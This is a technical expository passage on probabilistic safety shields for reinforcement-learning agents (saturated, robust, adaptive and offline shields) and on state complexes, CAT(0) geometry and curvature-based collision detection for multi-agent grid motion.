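Since no shield of this kind can have both properties in general, Heck and colleagues look for *saturated* shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. On the ice, one saturated shield allows lava on the left only, and another allows it on the right only. Neither is better, so somebody has to choose. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't provide an algorithm for finding one.

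The construction approaches saturation step by step instead. It begins with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices that the agent would like to make. The computer adds each choice to the allowed set, calculates the risk of the worst policy that the enlarged set permits, and keeps the choice only if that risk is within the limit. The order matters because accepting a useless choice early in the log can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later.

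An online version builds the log while the agent acts, but it updates the shield only between episodes, because an update in the middle of an episode would break the guarantee. On the ice, a run that went left would add "lava on the left" to the original shield, and a run that went right would add "lava on the right" to that same shield. Each addition is safe alone, but the agent's policy as a whole would again be certain to cause harm.

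Heck and colleagues compared the designs on a 5×3 slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery grids and a power management problem. They tested a greedy, a timid and a random agent in each environment. The figures below are for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid (13×8 cells), with a limit of 20 per cent.

| Shield | Guarantees the limit | Probability of harm | Share of choices allowed |
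|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | Yes | 0% | 20.7% |
| Cap on each action | No | 24.0% | 100% |
| Constructed online | Yes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Constructed from a log | Yes | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Constructed, without memory of the run | Yes | 5.4% | 23.9% |

In these tests, the pessimistic shield was about as strict as allowing only the safest actions. The constructed shields were usually the most permissive of those that stayed within the limit, but a simple cap sometimes did well by luck. For the greedy agent on the larger drone grid, the cap allowed 91.5 per cent of choices at a risk of 13.9 per cent, while the shield built from a log allowed 74.3 per cent at a risk of 20 per cent. A user could not have told from the cap's design which of the two grids was dangerous.

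Remembering the run takes some extra computation. On the drone grids, the online shield processed at least 700 queries per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the simplest shields. No constructed shield needed more than 500 megabytes, and most were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps.

### When the probabilities are estimates

All these calculations need exact values of P(s, a, s′), which a designer rarely has. A robot that slips 3 times in 100 tries may have a true slipping rate of 1 per cent or 8 per cent. If the designer puts 0.03 into the model, the resulting bound is exact for that rate but may not hold for the real robot.

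A *robust MDP* replaces each single distribution with a set of possible distributions, 𝒫(s, a). The agent chooses an action, and an opponent picks the distribution from the set. The equation for the minimum risk gains one more step:

V(s) = minₐ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ μ(s′) V(s′).

If each set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the problem is the safety game for the safe set, and every state outside the safe set gets the value 1. If each set contains only one distribution, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Sets estimated from data can fall anywhere between these extremes.

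Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the sets from samples. For each state and action, they count how often each next state followed and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If the robot tries a step 100 times and never slips, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of slipping runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6 per cent.

The confidence level must also hold for all the intervals at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval excludes the true value is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. With 1,000 transitions and a total error probability δ of 0.05, each interval may have an error probability of only 0.00005, which raises the upper end of the interval for the 100 clean tries to about 10 per cent. After 1,000 clean tries, the upper end is about 1 per cent.

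The interval for the probability of a slip always includes values above zero, however many trials pass without one. To rule out a slip, the designer must know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.05 and the observed outcomes are certain to have a combined probability above 0.95, no other outcome is possible.

### A shield that asks for a plan

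Their shield gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at the permitted probability of harm, p. With every action, the agent specifies how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these future budgets does not exceed the current budget, even under the worst distribution in the set, and that each budget is at least the upper bound β for that state.

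This guarantees the limit for the whole run. A harmful state requires a budget of 1, because β is 1 there. The average budget never rises above p, so the probability of ending in a harmful state can't exceed p.

The shield also avoids the impossibility result, which concerns shields that receive only the run so far and the current choice. On the ice with the two sides, an agent that wants to enter the lava on the left assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right before it slides. The average is 0.5, which is within the limit, and the shield then blocks the lava on the right. An agent with the opposite plan reverses the budgets. The budgets give the shield the missing information about what the agent would do on the other side.

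Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound for the robust MDP and, if β is the exact minimum risk, also optimal, in that an agent under the shield can earn as much as under any safe policy. With a looser β, it may lose some reward. Once the set comes from samples, the full safety claim reads:

The true model lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, every policy the shield allows has a probability of harm of at most p.

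With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the chance that the samples are misleading is at most 0.05, and if they aren't, the chance of harm in each later run is at most 0.1. Before sampling, the total chance of harm in any one later run is therefore at most 0.15. Sampling happens only once, so if the samples are misleading, the same faulty shield is used in every later run and the error doesn't average out.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield on two variants each of a media streaming task, a gridworld with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, used a 95 per cent confidence level, and compared the robust shield with one that used the true MDP and another that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The robust shield met the required safety level throughout. The shield that treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards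 but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. As the number of samples grew, the robust shield's rewards approached those of the shield with the true MDP.

With too little data, as in the slippery Pacman variant, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The measured safety rates come from 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a small probability of harm, so the main support for the robust shield is its proof. The comparison gives better evidence that treating estimates as exact is dangerous, because failures appeared even in so few episodes.

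### Learning the model on the job

The robust shield relies on a simulator that lets the designer try every action, including harmful ones, as often as necessary. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must gather its data in the environment itself. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. As the agent learns its task, the software counts transitions and, by default, recomputes the intervals and the shield after every 1,000 episodes.

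The shield allows an action if, in the worst model within the intervals, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's. It doesn't track past risk, so even if the intervals were correct, it would not bound the probability of harm over the whole run. The update rule that produces the default intervals also provides no confidence level for finite data.

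A shield that is cautious early in training can also block an action only because the agent has hardly tried it, and the agent then never learns whether the action is dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick a random action 5 per cent of the time without consulting the shield. When they restricted these random actions to those the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Exploring without the shield improves the final policy, but nothing limits the harm from those steps during training.

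The table gives the default shield's results, averaged over 100 repetitions. An episode is unsafe if the final policy reaches an unsafe state during it.

| Environment | Hazard | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | A stationary predator, with slips towards it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Holes, with slips in random directions | 57.05 | 3.6% |
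| Crossroads | A rewarding but risky road | 5.12 | 0% |
| Gravity | A well that pulls the agent in | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In the gravity environment, an unshielded agent achieved a return of 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes. An agent whose shield had the true probabilities achieved 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5 per cent. Uncertainty about the model therefore reduced the adaptive agent's return to less than half of 19.86, at a similar level of safety. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities.

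The aircraft result exceeds the nominal 5 per cent, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous actions it could find. Brorholt and colleagues also found that robust intervals did not always lead to safer policies. The agent found an imperfect route early and visited it often, so the route's intervals shrank and it looked safer than routes the agent had barely explored. The shield then kept the agent on that route.

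The crossroads environment tests the effect of the shield's horizon, the number of steps its safety bound covers. The agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps, and the more rewarding one carries a risk of entering an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the bound doesn't limit harm later on the road, and the agent chose the risky road. It earned a reward of 9.57 and was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes, exactly like the unshielded agent. With a horizon of 100, it took the safe road every time.

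### Learning from old records

Sometimes an agent can't collect new data, and the designer has only a fixed log of what an earlier policy did. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such a log before the new policy acts. They again assume the possible transitions are known. They put a margin of √(ln(2/δₜ) / 2N), from Hoeffding's inequality, around each estimated probability, where N is the number of times the state and action appear together in the log and δₜ is the error probability allowed for one transition.

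This margin is simple but wide. In the earlier example, with 1,000 transitions and a total error of 0.05, the margin is 23 percentage points after 100 tries and 7 after 1,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval for a slip that never occurred reached up to 10 per cent after 100 tries and 1 per cent after 1,000. Galesloot and colleagues mention that tighter intervals may be possible.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model lies within the intervals. In that case, every allowed action has some continuation that reaches the target without harm with probability at least 1 − θ. This guarantee covers only the best continuation of each action. Because the shield does not account for past risk, the probability of harm over a run can exceed θ if the agent keeps choosing the riskiest allowed action, as with the agent on the cliff path.

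The experiments added the shield to SPIBB and DUIPI, two methods that use a log to improve on the policy that produced it. The four test environments were randomly generated MDPs, a boat above a waterfall, an 8×8 frozen lake with holes, and a 7×7 Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. Across 1,000 repetitions, the shielded methods earned more reward than the unshielded ones when data was scarce, and the gap mostly closed as the logs grew. In Pacman, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every log size. On the frozen lake, shielded agents with small logs usually avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

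Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the returns, so their evidence for it is indirect. Only unsafe states carry negative rewards in these environments, so a policy with a negative average return must sometimes cause harm. A policy with a positive average return may still cause harm, since rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh a few accidents.

Other methods learn the risk directly, without a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a program to estimate the probability that an *option*, a plan lasting several steps, will finish safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than shields that look only one or a few steps ahead, with similar task performance. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a mode without a model and prove that its risk estimates converge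 to the right values. Convergence alone doesn't show how wrong an estimate is at a given time, so a designer who needs a reliable figure still needs a model with intervals.

### What breaks the bound

The confidence statement applies to the environment that produced the samples, which Brorholt and colleagues assume does not change. The robust shield tolerates some change, because the opponent in a robust MDP may pick a different distribution at every step. If the interval for the slipping rate is 2 to 4 per cent, the rate can change within that range during a run and the bound still holds. But if rain raises the rate to 6 per cent, the bound fails, and the old samples would not show this.

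Merging states can also invalidate the bound. The proofs still hold if, for every action, the merged states have the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. Suppose a designer merges dry cells, where the agent slips 1 per cent of the time, with icy cells, where it slips 9 per cent of the time. Samples taken equally from both give an estimate near 5 per cent, so an agent that spends its time on the ice faces nearly twice the estimated risk. More data makes this worse, because the interval narrows around an estimate that is wrong for both kinds of cell. Heck and colleagues, whose framework assumes a fully known MDP, say that extending it to merged models will need careful treatment of the guarantees.

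Hidden state has a similar effect, but the designer can't undo it by splitting the merged states again. If a drone's sensors give the same reading whether or not another aircraft is behind a building, a shield that needs the exact state can't look up the right risk. Goodall and Belardinelli note that safety is still attainable if the structure of possible transitions is known. One way is to track every state the agent could be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. The drone would then have to stay clear of the corner until its sensors showed that no aircraft was behind the building.

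## Turning independent moves into a geometric space

When several agents share a room, many of their moves are independent. If Alice steps north at one end of the room and Bob steps east at the other, they reach the same state whether Alice goes first, Bob goes first, or they move together. In the state graph, their moves form a 4-cycle, a closed walk through four states. The graph also contains 4-cycles that don't come from independent moves, and its structure alone isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds.

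Abrams and Ghrist (2004), in *State Complexes for Metamorphic Robots*, proposed filling in the cycles that come from independent moves. This turns the graph into a *state complex*, a space built from squares, cubes and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Their robots change shape by moving identical modules on a lattice. Ghrist and Peterson (2007), in *The Geometry and Topology of Reconfiguration*, extended the idea to any system that changes through local, reversible moves. Abrams and Ghrist use the complex to find faster plans, while Ghrist and Peterson mainly study which spaces can arise as state complexes. Both papers account for collisions only through the rules for moves.

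### What a move reads and what it changes

As in Burns and Tang's gridworlds, a state is a full set of cell labels. A *generator* is a local rule for relabelling a few cells, and it has three parts:

- The *support* is the set of cells whose labels determine whether the move is possible.
- The *trace* is the part of the support that the move changes.
- The two *local states* are the labels on the support before and after the move. They differ only on the trace.

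A generator is *admissible* at a state if the labels on its support match one of its two local states. Applying the generator replaces those labels with the ones from the other local state. The two local states have no fixed order, so an agent can undo every move. Irreversible moves, such as a fall into lava, don't fit this scheme. Neither do the steps of a computer program, which need a version with one-way edges.

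When an agent steps into an empty cell, the support and the trace are the same two cells, and when it pushes an object, they are the same three cells in a row. They differ if a move needs clearance. For example, if a forklift may move between cells 1 and 2 of a corridor only when cell 3 is empty, the support is cells 1, 2 and 3, but the trace is only cells 1 and 2.

A set of generators *commutes* if no trace meets another generator's support:

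TR(φᵢ) ∩ SUP(φⱼ) = ∅ for all i ≠ j.

Supports may overlap as long as no move changes the shared cells. For a second forklift to move from cell 5 to cell 4, cell 3 must also be empty. The two moves commute, and the forklifts end up with one empty cell between them.

Two moves that give the same result in either order may still not be independent. Abrams and Ghrist give the example of a flat robot made of square modules, in which whole rows and columns can slide. Sliding a certain row and a certain column in either order produces the same shape, so the moves form a 4-cycle. But a column that has slid halfway blocks the row, so the robot can't make both moves at once. Under the rule, these moves are not independent because their traces share a cell.

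### Building the complex

Burns and Tang build the state graph by breadth-first search. The computer starts with a list containing one starting state. It repeatedly takes the first state off the list, applies every admissible generator, draws an edge to each result and adds any new states to the end of the list. When the list is empty, the graph contains every state that the agents can reach from the start.

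The computer then finds the 4-cycles and fills each one that comes from two commuting moves with a square. In general, n commuting moves lead to 2ⁿ states, one for each subset of the moves, and an n-dimensional cube fills the space between them. Three agents with room to step independently give eight states, twelve edges, six squares and one solid cube.

Abrams and Ghrist argue that the complex is often simpler than the graph, even though it has more parts. If ten agents can each make one independent move, the graph has 1,024 states and 5,120 edges, while the complex is a single ten-dimensional cube.

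Each move in a gridworld involves exactly one agent, so a room with one agent and one ball has no squares. The 3×3 room with two agents, from the first section, has 44 squares. Its 12 borders between cells form 66 pairs. In 22 of these pairs, both borders touch a common cell. Each of the other 44 pairs gives one square.

### Two agents in a 2×2 room

The top row has cells a and b, and the bottom row has cells c and d. Two indistinguishable agents have six possible states. In four of them (ab, cd, ac and bd) the agents are in adjacent cells, and in the other two (ad and bc) they are diagonal to each other. Each adjacent state has one move to each diagonal state, giving eight edges. A 4-cycle must pass through both diagonal states and two of the four adjacent states, so there are six 4-cycles.

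Burns and Tang show that only two of the six are filled. In the cycle ac, bc, bd, ad, one agent moves along the top row and the other along the bottom row. In the cycle ab, bc, cd, ad, each agent moves up and down its own column. In both cases, the two agents' moves share no cells.

The cycle ab, bc, ac, ad is one of the four unfilled ones. Suppose Alice starts in a and Bob in b. Alice moves down to c, Bob moves across to a, and Alice moves through d to b. Now a and b are occupied again, but the agents have swapped places by making half a turn around each other. Going around the cycle a second time completes the turn.

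An unfilled cycle is a hole in the space, and it separates plans that differ in more than the order of independent moves. Two plans with the same start and end belong to the same *homotopy class* if a planner can turn one into the other by swapping commuting moves and by adding or deleting moves that immediately undo each other. In one short plan from ab to ac, both agents take one step anticlockwise. In the other, Alice waits while Bob walks clockwise through d to c. A hole lies between these plans, so they belong to different classes.

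A hole can appear even where there is no danger. For example, a single agent walking around an empty 2×2 block traces an unfilled cycle. Burns and Tang later fill these cycles too, which matters for detecting collisions.

### Thin and fat triangles

Each square or cube is flat, but curvature can appear where several of them meet. If four squares meet at a point, the angles around it add up to 360 degrees and the surface is flat there. Three squares add up to only 270 degrees and form the corner of a box, which has positive curvature. Five or more squares add up to more than 360 degrees, so the surface ruffles and has negative curvature.

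Non-positive curvature can be defined in any dimension using triangles. A triangle consists of three points and a shortest path within the space between each pair. A chord is a shortest path between two points on the triangle's sides. The triangle is *thin* if none of its chords is longer than the matching chord in a triangle on flat paper with the same side lengths. A space has *non-positive curvature* if every sufficiently small triangle is thin.

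A Y-shaped track with three arms of length 1 contains a very thin triangle, whose corners are the ends of the arms. The corners are 2 apart along the track, and the midpoint of each side is the junction, at distance 1 from the opposite corner. In a flat triangle with sides of length 2, that distance would be about 1.73.

On the surface of a hollow box with unit sides, the far ends of the three edges that meet at a corner form a fat triangle. Its sides, measured across the faces, are about 1.41 long. The shortest route along the surface from one vertex to the midpoint of the opposite side is about 1.58, compared with 1.22 in a flat triangle with the same side lengths. Moving the three vertices equally closer to the corner shrinks all these distances in proportion, so fat triangles can be arbitrarily small.

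### Gromov's test

Checking every triangle in a large complex is impractical. In 1987 the mathematician Mikhail Gromov proved that it is enough to examine each vertex separately, without measuring anything.

The test uses *simplices*, which are points, line segments, filled triangles, solid tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. If you draw a tiny sphere around a vertex of a cube complex, the cubes cut it into simplices, and together these form the vertex's *link*. In a state complex, the link records which of the available moves commute:

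| Moves at the state | Part of the complex | Part of the link |
|---|---|---|
| One available move | Edge | Point |
| Two commuting moves | Corner of a square | Line segment |
| Three commuting moves | Corner of a cube | Filled triangle |
| Four commuting moves | Corner of a 4-cube | Solid tetrahedron |

A link is *flag* if every set of vertices, every two of which are joined by an edge, spans a filled simplex. Gromov's theorem states that a finite-dimensional cube complex has non-positive curvature if and only if the link of every vertex is flag. At the corner of a hollow box, the link is an empty triangle, so it is not flag. Filling the box with a solid cube also fills the triangle, which makes the link flag.

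In the 2×2 room, the state ad has four available moves, which form two commuting pairs, so its link is two separate line segments. No three points in the link are all connected to one another, so there are no triangles to fill and the state passes.

### Why every state complex passes

Abrams and Ghrist prove that the same is true of every state in every system of this kind. Suppose that several moves are available at a state and that each pair commutes. Then no move's trace meets the support of any other move in the set. This is also the condition for the whole set to commute, so the construction has already added a cube for it. It has added only one, because the state and the moves determine the cube. Every set of points connected in pairs therefore spans exactly one simplex, and by Gromov's theorem the space is nonpositively curved. The only further assumption Ghrist and Peterson need is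 that the number of moves available at a state has a fixed limit.

The proof depends on each move being local. Suppose three robots stand at a charging station and at least one must always stay. Any two can leave together, but all three can't. If a designer fills a square for every permitted pair, the state with all three at the station becomes the corner of a hollow box, where the curvature is positive. In Abrams and Ghrist's original example, a robot made of hexagonal modules must stay in one piece so that power can reach every module. Any two of three moves leave it connected, but all three together break it apart.

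The designer could make the theorem apply again by writing the rule into the supports, so that each robot's move also depends on the positions of the other two. Each move's trace would then overlap the supports of the other robots' moves, and no two moves would commute. The complex would have seven states, nine edges and no squares. It would pass Gromov's test, but two robots could no longer leave at the same time.

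### Shortening a plan

Non-positive curvature helps a planner turn a slow plan into a faster one. If every move takes one unit of time and commuting moves can share a step, a plan's duration is its number of steps. A robot system that makes n commuting moves at once crosses an n-dimensional cube from one corner to the opposite corner.

Abrams and Ghrist's algorithm takes any plan and improves it locally:

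1. Go through the plan and compare each step with the next one.
2. Bring forward every move from the later step that commutes with all the moves in the earlier step.
3. Delete moves that undo each other, and any steps left empty.
4. Repeat until a pass no longer shortens the plan.

If Alice takes three steps at one end of a room and Bob then takes three at the other, the algorithm turns a six-step plan into a three-step plan. In a larger example, three hexagonal modules cross a row of N others. A simple planner that moves one module at a time needs 3N + 13 steps, which the algorithm reduces to N + 2. For a row of 100 modules, the plan goes from 313 steps to 102.

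The algorithm never builds the whole complex, which is usually far too large. For a fixed set of generators, its running time grows at most with the square of the plan's length.

Local improvement often stops at a plan that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best. Abrams and Ghrist draw a small complex with positive curvature where this happens. They prove that it can't happen in a state complex, so the algorithm always ends with a fastest plan in the original plan's homotopy class.

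A different class may contain a faster plan. If an agent walks five cells clockwise around a pillar to reach a cell three steps away in the other direction, the algorithm leaves the plan unchanged, because the pillar is a hole. Searching for the best class is harder. Negative curvature speeds up the shortening but slows this search, because the number of states within a given distance grows exponentially.

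The algorithm also needs a plan to start with. *Reconfiguration of Squares Using a Constant Number of Moves Each* (2026) shows that for several square robots, deciding whether a plan exists remains NP-hard in most cases, even if each robot may move only a fixed number of times. The main exceptions involve unit-size robots. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for NP-hard problems.

### When there is only one class

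If every loop in a space can shrink to a point, the space is *simply connected*, and all plans between two states belong to one homotopy class. A simply connected space with non-positive curvature is called CAT(0). All its triangles are thin, not just the small ones, and exactly one shortest path connects any two points. Every state complex has non-positive curvature, but only some are CAT(0). The state complex of the 2×2 room with two agents is not CAT(0) because it has a hole.

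A standard example is a robotic arm that Abrams and Ghrist introduced. It has n links of equal length and is fixed at one end, and each link points north or east. Two consecutive links that point in different directions can swap directions, and the last link can switch between north and east.

When an arm with three links lies flat, its position is written EEE. Its only move is to turn the last link, which gives EEN. To get closer to upright, it must then swap the last two links, which gives ENE. From there, swapping the first two links and turning the last one are moves that commute, and together they lead to NEN. Another swap gives NNE, and another turn gives NNN, the upright arm. The eight positions therefore form a single square with a tail of two edges at each of two opposite corners.

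This route consists of six changes. The first must come before the second, the second before the third and fourth, both of those before the fifth, and the fifth before the sixth. A *poset with inconsistent pairs* (PIP) lists the changes, which of them must come before which, and which pairs exclude each other. The arm has no such pairs, but an agent at a fork does, because it can't enter both corridors without backtracking. Each state corresponds to a set of changes that includes every member's prerequisites and no excluded pair.

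*Geodesics in CAT(0) Cubical Complexes* (2011) proves that every PIP describes exactly one CAT(0) cube complex with a chosen starting vertex, and that every such complex has a PIP. A mathematician can therefore show that a state complex is CAT(0) just by finding its PIP. Ardila, Baker and Yatchak did this for the arm in *Moving robots efficiently using the combinatorics of CAT(0) cubical complexes* (2013). An arm with n links has 2ⁿ positions, but its PIP has only n(n + 1)/2 changes. For 20 links, that is 1,048,576 positions and 210 changes.

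The PIP also gives the fastest plan. At each step, the robot makes every change it still needs whose prerequisites are complete. The number of steps equals the length of the longest chain of changes that must follow one another. The three-link arm gets from flat to upright in five steps, and the 20-link arm makes its 210 moves in 39 steps. Ardila and colleagues give a simple rule for converting the PIP when the robot starts from another position. They also prove that splitting moves into parts and overlapping them would not save time.

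The same method works for arms in narrower spaces. *The configuration space of a robotic arm in a tunnel* (2016) proves that the complex is CAT(0) for a tunnel of any width and an arm that can also point south. *CAT(0) geometry, robots, and society* (Ardila–Mantilla, 2019) describes software that computes and animates the lowest-cost and fastest routes for this arm. *The configuration space of a robotic arm over a graph* (2021) applies PIPs to another family of arms.

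Researchers disagree about which distance a robot should minimise. *Why CAT(0) cube complexes should be replaced with median graphs* (2023) argues that geometric group theory, a branch of pure mathematics, should replace these complexes and their straight-line distance with graphs. It limits the argument to that field and considers straight-line distance right for robots, because the straight line across a square moves two joints at once. *A polynomial time algorithm to compute geodesics in CAT(0) cubical complexes* (2017) shows how to find such lines efficiently. But straight-line distance gives two simultaneous moves a length of √2, which Ardila–Mantilla finds unrealistic for robots, preferring to count either moves or time. Measuring time also favours simultaneous moves, so the case for straight-line distance in robotics looks weak.

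A robot that moves at random may not find a short route even when one exists. Ardila–Mantilla, Banerjee and Weir (2024), in *Markov chains, CAT(0) cube complexes, and enumeration*, used the PIP of the arm in a tunnel to find a bottleneck. In a tunnel of width 2 or more, removing just n + 1 positions splits the complex into two large parts. For width 2, the smaller part contains about 35 per cent of all positions when the arm is long. If the arm moves at random, the time until it is about equally likely to be in any position therefore grows exponentially with the number of links.

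### Robots on tracks

Collisions become harder to resolve when robots run on tracks. *Configuration Spaces, Braids, and Robotics* (Ghrist, 2007) gives the example of two people with trolleys in a supermarket, who can swerve in a wide aisle, but one of them has to back out if the aisle is only as wide as a trolley. On a Y-shaped track with one stop at the junction and one at the end of each arm, two distinguishable robots have twelve possible states, which twelve moves connect in a single ring. Robots at the ends of two arms need six moves to swap places, and one of them has to wait in the third arm.

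Ghrist and Peterson also model robots that each have their own track, where the tracks may cross. The designer divides every track into short segments, and a move slides one robot along one segment. That segment is the move's trace. The move's support contains the trace and every segment of another track on which a moving robot could hit this one. The move is admissible only if no other robot is at either end of any of those segments of other tracks.

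Suppose an east–west track and a north–south track, each with four stops numbered 0 to 3, cross between stops 1 and 2. Either robot may go through the crossing only if the other is at stop 0 or stop 3. The 16 joint positions form a 4×4 grid. Without the crossing, the grid would have 24 edges and nine filled squares. The enlarged supports remove four edges and the five squares that form a cross in the middle. Four squares remain, one in each corner, and single edges join them into a ring. The two ways round the ring differ in which robot uses the crossing first.

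If both robots start at stop 0 and want to reach stop 3, the fastest plan takes five steps. The first robot goes through the crossing in the second step. In the third step, it clears the crossing area while the other robot moves to stop 1. The rule is slightly too strict, because a small robot waiting at stop 1 might not be in the way. Shorter segments would reduce this excess strictness but add more states.

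The robots never collide as long as they make only admissible moves and make moves simultaneously only when those moves commute. This is an absolute safety bound, but its proof depends on the supports that the designer wrote down and doesn't use curvature. If the designer forgot that the tracks cross, all nine squares would be filled, and the complex would still pass Gromov's test at every state. The shortening algorithm could then turn a safe plan, in which one robot crosses after the other, into a three-step plan that sends both into the crossing at the same time.

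## Detecting possible collisions from curvature

An agent in an empty 3×3 room can walk from one corner to the opposite corner by six shortest routes. The same agent makes every move, so the state complex from the previous section has no squares, and each of the four 2×2 blocks leaves a hole. Each route is therefore in its own homotopy class, even though no obstacles separate the routes.

If a pillar stands in the middle cell, only two shortest routes remain, one on each side of it, and the difference between them matters. But the complex has holes both with and without the pillar, and an unfilled square alone doesn't show that it is only empty floor.

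Burns and Tang changed the complex to remove these spurious holes. They released a preprint in January 2022 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2023. The two had hoped to prove that the new complex never has positive curvature, according to *Enter the gridworld*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where Burns did his doctorate. They found many exceptions instead, and then noticed that the exceptions marked states from which two agents could collide.

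### Filling in the dances

A *dance* is the closed walk of one agent around an otherwise empty 2×2 block of cells. It passes through four states, one for each position of the agent in the block. Its support is the whole block, because the agent occupies one cell and needs the other three to be empty.

The *modified complex* starts from the same state graph. Take any l moves and m dances that are available at a state. If no two of them share a cell, the construction fills in a cube of dimension

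l + 2m.

A move adds one dimension because it gives an agent two possible positions. A dance adds two because it gives an agent four positions, arranged in a square. One dance therefore fills a square, and a dance in one corner of a large room together with a move in another corner fills a solid cube with eight states. Two dances far apart fill a four-dimensional cube with 16 states. With m = 0, the rule gives the cubes of the original complex, so the modification adds cubes without removing any.

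In the empty 3×3 room with one agent, the four dances fill all four holes. The complex becomes a flat sheet of four squares, and the six routes now belong to one class. With a pillar in the middle, every 2×2 block contains it, so the agent can't dance and the hole around the pillar remains. The 2×2 room with two agents also keeps its hole, because its only block always contains both agents. That hole comes from the agents making half a turn around each other, which is the kind of motion Burns and Tang wanted the complex to represent.

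### A box with a missing corner

In the original complex, moves that commute in pairs also commute all together, which rules out positive curvature. Dances break this argument.

Cell (x, y) is in column x and row y, counting from 0 at the bottom left. Alice is at (0, 0) and Bob is at (2, 1), with no other agents nearby. Alice can dance in the block formed by (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and Bob can step left into (1, 1). His step shares no cell with Alice's step right or her step up. Three squares therefore meet at this state: one for Alice's dance, one for her step right combined with Bob's step left, and one for her step up combined with Bob's step left. A solid cube would combine the whole dance with Bob's step, but both use (1, 1), so the construction leaves the cube out.

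Alice has four positions in her dance and Bob has two in his step, which makes eight arrangements, one for each corner of the cube. The agents are in different cells in seven of these, but both are in (1, 1) in the eighth. The three squares are the faces of a hollow cube that meet at the current state, and the opposite corner is missing because it would be a collision.

The corner of a hollow box has positive curvature, and the box here is hollow because two agents would end up in the same cell. Positive curvature can therefore indicate a possible collision.

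### The theorem

Gromov's test requires every set of pairwise connected points in a state's link to span a filled simplex. Burns and Tang prove that, in a room that contains only agents, the modified complex can fail this test in just two ways:

- The link contains an empty triangle, and two agents stand a knight's move apart, as on a chessboard.
- The link contains an empty tetrahedron, whose four faces are all filled, and two agents stand two diagonal steps apart.

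Each failure involves only two agents, however many are in the room. As OIST's article describes the patterns, one agent can interrupt the other's dance when they are a knight's move apart, and two dances can collide when the agents are two diagonal steps apart.

The proof is a short case check. Take a set of available moves whose points in the link are all connected to one another, meaning that every two of the moves belong to a common square. Two moves by different agents belong to a common square only if they share no cell, and two moves by the same agent only if they are the two possible first steps of a dance, such as right and up. Opposite moves, such as left and right, never belong to a common square, so each agent contributes at most two moves to the set, and an agent that contributes two can dance.

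So the set consists of single moves by some agents and dances by others. If none of these overlap, the construction has already added a cube for them, which fills the simplex. The single moves can't overlap each other, because any two of them belong to a common square. Any gap must therefore come from a dance that overlaps a move or another dance.

Suppose first that Alice can dance from (0, 0), in the same block as before, and that Bob's move overlaps her dance. His move shares no cell with either of her first steps, so it avoids (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the overlap must be at (1, 1). That cell is empty, since otherwise Alice couldn't dance, so Bob steps into it from outside the block. He must be at (2, 1) or (1, 2), both a knight's move from Alice. Her two first steps and his one step form the empty triangle.

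Suppose the dances of Alice and Bob overlap, but neither agent's first steps touch the other's dance. Bob's two first steps cover three cells of his block, so the shared cell must be the fourth, diagonally opposite him. By the same reasoning, it is also diagonally opposite Alice, at (1, 1). Bob could therefore only be at (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2). From (2, 0), he would step left into (1, 0), which Alice's step right also uses. From (0, 2), he would step down into (0, 1), which her step up also uses. Bob must therefore be at (2, 2), two diagonal steps from Alice.

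In this position, any three of the four first steps span a filled triangle, because one agent's whole dance is still compatible with a single step by the other. Filling the tetrahedron would require the two whole dances to be compatible, but only 15 of their 4 × 4 = 16 combined positions are real states. The remaining one would again put both agents in (1, 1).

A larger unfilled set must also contain an overlap, so it contains one of these two patterns. No third kind of gap is possible.

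### The two patterns on the grid

The diagram shows the patterns with Alice at A and Bob at B. The cells marked o must be empty, x is the empty cell where the agents could meet, and the cells marked with a dot can contain anything.

```
Knight's move        Two diagonal steps

  .  .  .                .  o  B
  o  x  B                o  x  o
  A  o  .                A  o  .
```

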